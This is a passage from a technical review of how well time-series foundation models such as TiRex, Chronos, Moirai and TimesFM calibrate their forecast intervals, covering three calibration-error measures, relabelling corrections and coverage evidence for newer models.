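Adler and colleagues then asked whether the form of the output matters. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained new last layers on its internal vectors, using the synthetic series in TSMixup. One layer output quantiles, and the others output the parameters of a normal distribution, a Student-t distribution, or a mixture of normal, Student-t, log-normal and Laplace distributions. The new quantile layer forecast as well as the original, so retraining a layer this way did not make the forecasts worse.

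The quantile, Student-t and mixture layers had nearly the same calibration error on every dataset. The normal layer was worse in most cases, with intervals that were consistently too wide. Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution isn't flexible enough, and heavy tails would produce this error. Suppose the forecast errors follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A normal distribution fitted to them by maximum likelihood has the same standard deviation, 1.73, which a few very large errors inflate. Its 80% interval covers 89% of outcomes, and its 50% interval covers 67%.

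So a quantile layer avoids the damage from a badly chosen shape, but so does a flexible distribution. An important limit of the test is that each network had already learned its internal vectors from the quantile loss before its last layer was replaced. A network trained on a likelihood from the start might behave differently.

### A good WQL with poor coverage

The same study shows that a low WQL does not guarantee good calibration. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest WQL of the seven methods, 56.3 against 56.6 for TiRex, but its calibration error was 14.1 points, compared with 3.1 for TiRex. Within most datasets, the WQL of individual series closely followed the error of the median forecast.

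The WQL is a proper way to compare forecasts, but wrong intervals often raise it only slightly. Suppose outcomes are normal and a model's median is perfect, but its intervals are 25% too narrow. Its 80% intervals then cover only 66% of outcomes, yet its CRPS is less than 2% higher than that of a perfect forecast. On GIFT-Eval, the CRPS of Chronos-2 is 6.5% higher than that of TimesFM-3, so a slightly better median could offset the penalty for badly narrow intervals.

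### Forecasts rolled forward

Models did become over-confident when they fed their own forecasts back in. Adler and colleagues forecast 256 steps with Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0, in blocks of up to 128 steps, and all three gave intervals that were too narrow. Moirai's branching method, which continues from each decile, did worst with short blocks, and its coverage was often more than 15 percentage points too low with blocks of 16 or 32 steps. Sampling 100 paths gave better calibration than branching for the same block length, but took more computation. TiRex and YingLong, which don't need to feed forecasts back in, were usually better calibrated than either method and showed no clear bias towards narrow or wide intervals.

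Sampling also has a flaw when a model forecasts in blocks. The model gives separate quantiles for each step, so a very high draw for Monday can be followed by a very low one for Tuesday. The sampled history is therefore more jagged than a real one, and the model forecasts the next block from it. If the model averages over these recent values, its next forecast will start too close to the centre and lose some of the uncertainty from the previous block.

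The Forecasting Company's report on its own models, *t0* (2026), compared the accuracy of the options. For forecasts of 3,072 steps made in blocks of 1,024, continuing from each quantile gave a CRPS 4.8% lower than continuing from the median. But a single pass over all 3,072 steps, three times the model's normal limit, was almost as accurate and took one fourteenth of the time. The test didn't measure coverage.

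### Errors that cancel

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) evaluates 14 models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval. It again uses the nine deciles, but calculates the error in three ways.

The pooled error is the gap between coverage and the level when all steps and series are combined. Suppose demand has a mean of 500 on each of the next two days, with a standard deviation of 15 on the first day and 25 on the second. A model that assumes a standard deviation of 20 on both days forecasts a P90 of 525.6 for each. Coverage is 95.6% on the first day and 84.7% on the second, which averages 90.2%, so the pooled error at this level is only 0.2 points.

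The step-wise error is the average of the gaps measured at each step. Here the gaps are 5.6 and 5.3 points, and the step-wise error is 5.4 points.

The value-conditioned error goes further by measuring coverage separately for forecasts of similar size within each step. Suppose a forecaster for the shop with quiet and busy days exaggerates the difference between them, so that the P90 is 10 units too low on quiet days and 10 too high on busy ones. Coverage is 78.3% on quiet days and 96.3% on busy days, or 87.3% overall. The overall gap from the 90% target is 2.7 points, but the gaps for low and high forecasts average 9.0 points.

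Each error is at least as large as the one before, because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. Splitting the outcomes into steps, or into groups with similar forecasts, can stop positive and negative gaps from cancelling. But even the strictest error can be zero when the forecasts carry little information. A forecaster who issues 556.8 every day in that shop scores zero, because all the forecasts fall into one group with 90% coverage.

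The table gives average errors in percentage points for seven of the models.

| Model | Output | Pooled | Step-wise | Value-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Moirai 1.1, base | Mixture of distributions | 5.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
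| Chronos (2024), base | Value bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | Samples | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. The two studies' pooled results roughly agree for the models they both tested. TiRex's errors on Adler's six datasets average 5.6 points, and Chronos-Bolt's average 5.8. Adler and colleagues called such numbers good after comparing them with two weak baselines, while the November researchers examined the errors that pooling had hidden.

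On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the smallest version of Moirai 1.1 had a pooled calibration error of only 0.8 points but a step-wise error of 9.8. Its coverage varied with the time of day and was as much as 38 points off target at some hours. The pooled error would therefore be misleading for a traffic planner who cares about the morning rush.

The same model's errors depended on the forecast value. When it predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its P10. Other models' forecasts were also too extreme in both directions, so outcomes fell below high forecasts and above low ones too often.

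Some of the value-conditioned error is due to chance, because with limited data some groups of forecasts will have unusual coverage by luck, which raises the estimate even for a perfectly calibrated model. When the November researchers subtracted the expected effect of luck, the extra error from conditioning on the value fell from 3.7 to 1.7 points for TiRex and from 2.4 to 0.6 for TimesFM-2.5. The extra step-wise error is better established, since it was statistically significant in 82% of the model and dataset combinations they could test.

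All three measures are also unreliable when many outcomes have the same value. The slow-selling product from the first section sells nothing on 74% of days, so its true deciles up to 0.7 are all zero and each covers 74% of outcomes. Even a perfect forecaster would have a calibration error of 29 points. Solar power causes the same problem because its output is zero at night.

Calibration was worse for longer forecasts. On the 21 configurations with several horizons, the average pooled error over all models rose from 5.6 points for short forecasts (about 49 steps) to 9.7 points for long ones (about 737 steps). The error at the worst step rose from 13 to 30 points.

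### Relabelling the levels

A user can correct some of these errors without retraining the model. Relabelling measures how often outcomes fall below each predicted quantile on held-out data, then treats that quantile as a forecast for the measured level. In daily traffic data from Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes. In the earliest part of the data, 5% of outcomes fell below the model's 0.021 quantile and 95% fell below its 0.975 quantile. Using those two quantiles as the ends of the interval raised coverage on the later data to 91%. Conformal correction shifts the forecast values, whereas relabelling picks a different quantile from the same forecast.

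Relabelling needs outputs beyond the level the user wants. If a decile model's P90 covers 84% of outcomes, it is really a P84, but the model has no higher output to use as the P90. Extending a correction beyond the levels used to fit it is also risky. When the researchers fitted the usual relabelling curve on the deciles and applied it at level 0.99, the average coverage error there was 10.6 points, twice as large as with no correction. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth two-parameter curve, reduced the error to 2.7 points.

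They fitted the curves on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested them on the rest, for 42 configurations. The pooled error fell by 37%, the step-wise error by 19% and the value-conditioned error by 15%. The step-wise error improved for 62% of model-dataset combinations, so relabelling often made a model worse. When they fitted the curves on randomly chosen forecasts instead of the earliest ones, the pooled error fell by 67%. Real users can't do that, and the difference suggests that coverage drifts over time.

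The reason for the smaller step-wise gain is that one curve applies to every step. In the two-day example, the pooled coverage of the P90 is already 90.2%, so a curve fitted to pooled data would leave it almost unchanged. The user could try other levels:

| Level used as the P90 | Forecast for both days | Coverage, day 1 | Coverage, day 2 | Pooled error | Step-wise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
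| 0.85 | 520.7 | 91.7% | 79.7% | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 525.6 | 95.6% | 84.7% | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.945 | 532.0 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Raising the level raises coverage on both days, which helps the second day and hurts the first. Lowering it does the opposite. No level gives a step-wise error below 4.2 points here. The researchers proved that no single relabelling can bring the step-wise error below half of the original difference between the step-wise and pooled errors. Raising the level cannot reduce over-coverage at any step, and lowering it cannot reduce under-coverage, so at least the smaller of the two totals remains. In this example the limit is 2.6 points.

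Relabelling each day separately would fix both, with level 0.83 for the first and 0.945 for the second, but each relabelling would be fitted to fewer held-out outcomes. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) also corrects each step separately for Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5. It fits a GARCH model to the past errors at each step, over a window of 256 time points, so that the intervals can widen when recent errors become more volatile.

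### How much is due to the loss

Neither study isolates the effect of the quantile loss. The strongest evidence for it is that most models trained on it have small pooled errors, including three of the five lowest in November. Chronos-Bolt's pooled error was also half that of the original Chronos, but Amazon changed the design along with the loss.

Other results suggest that the loss matters less than the model and the data. Moirai 1.1, trained with a likelihood, was about as well calibrated as TiRex. Three kinds of output layer were equally good on the same networks. N-BEATS, trained with the quantile loss, was poorly calibrated. TiRex, with the same weights, had an error of 1.2 points on online reviews and 19.2 on patents, a much larger difference than between any two of the quantile models in November. The quantile loss seems to be a sound choice, with most of the remaining error due to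 other causes, above all how closely the new series resembles the training data.

Salesforce replaced the likelihood with the pinball loss while developing Moirai 2.0. This came closest to a direct test of how the change affects coverage, but Salesforce reported only the MASE and the CRPS, so the effect is unknown.

### Models too new for either study

Neither study included TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0 or Timestral. Jain and Sen (2026) announced Google's model in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August, with claims about its accuracy. The best independent evidence on its coverage is in *Foundation or Formula?*, which simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes. At every series length, the model's 80% intervals covered between 80% and 83% of outcomes when averaged over the processes. For single combinations of process and length, coverage ranged from 58% to 92%, so high and low coverage offset each other in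 the averages, as in the November study. Automatic ARIMA's coverage was somewhat further from 80% on average.

In a separate simulation with 48-step forecasts, TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24. On real monthly series from the M4 competition, its coverage in the official test period was 76.1%, against 81.2% for its predecessor, TimesFM-2.5. Over several test periods, TimesFM-3's coverage was 76.5%, against 80.1% for a simple average of three classical methods, though its pinball loss was slightly lower. A user who needs 80% coverage would prefer the classical average there.

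The company Macrocosm tested several recent models on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026, forecasting each day's prices at 9 a.m. the day before. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 82% of prices, compared with 76% for TiRex-2 and 75% for Chronos-2 and t0-beta. The t0 models missed the most extreme price spikes, which matter most to power buyers.

The Forecasting Company also checked its first model, t0-alpha, on all 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, where its 80% intervals covered 78.4% of outcomes. The model's highest output is the P90, which the software returns even when a user requests the P99, so the P99 covered only 89.3% of outcomes. Adding exponential tails without retraining raised this to 98.4%. On a subset of 12 tasks, Chronos-2, which predicts the P99 directly, also covered 98.4% at that level, but its 80% intervals covered only 74.4%.

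There is less evidence on the other two models. *Toto 2.0* cites calibration as a reason that leading models use quantile outputs, but the coverage figures for Toto in *t0* come from an older version that draws samples. Mistral's *Timestral* (2026) reports its headline results on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, none of which scores coverage separately. Before relying on a P90 from these models, users can check it by counting how often past outcomes fell below it at each step. With 300 independent past forecasts, the standard error of that coverage is 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect most of the larger errors that both studies found.
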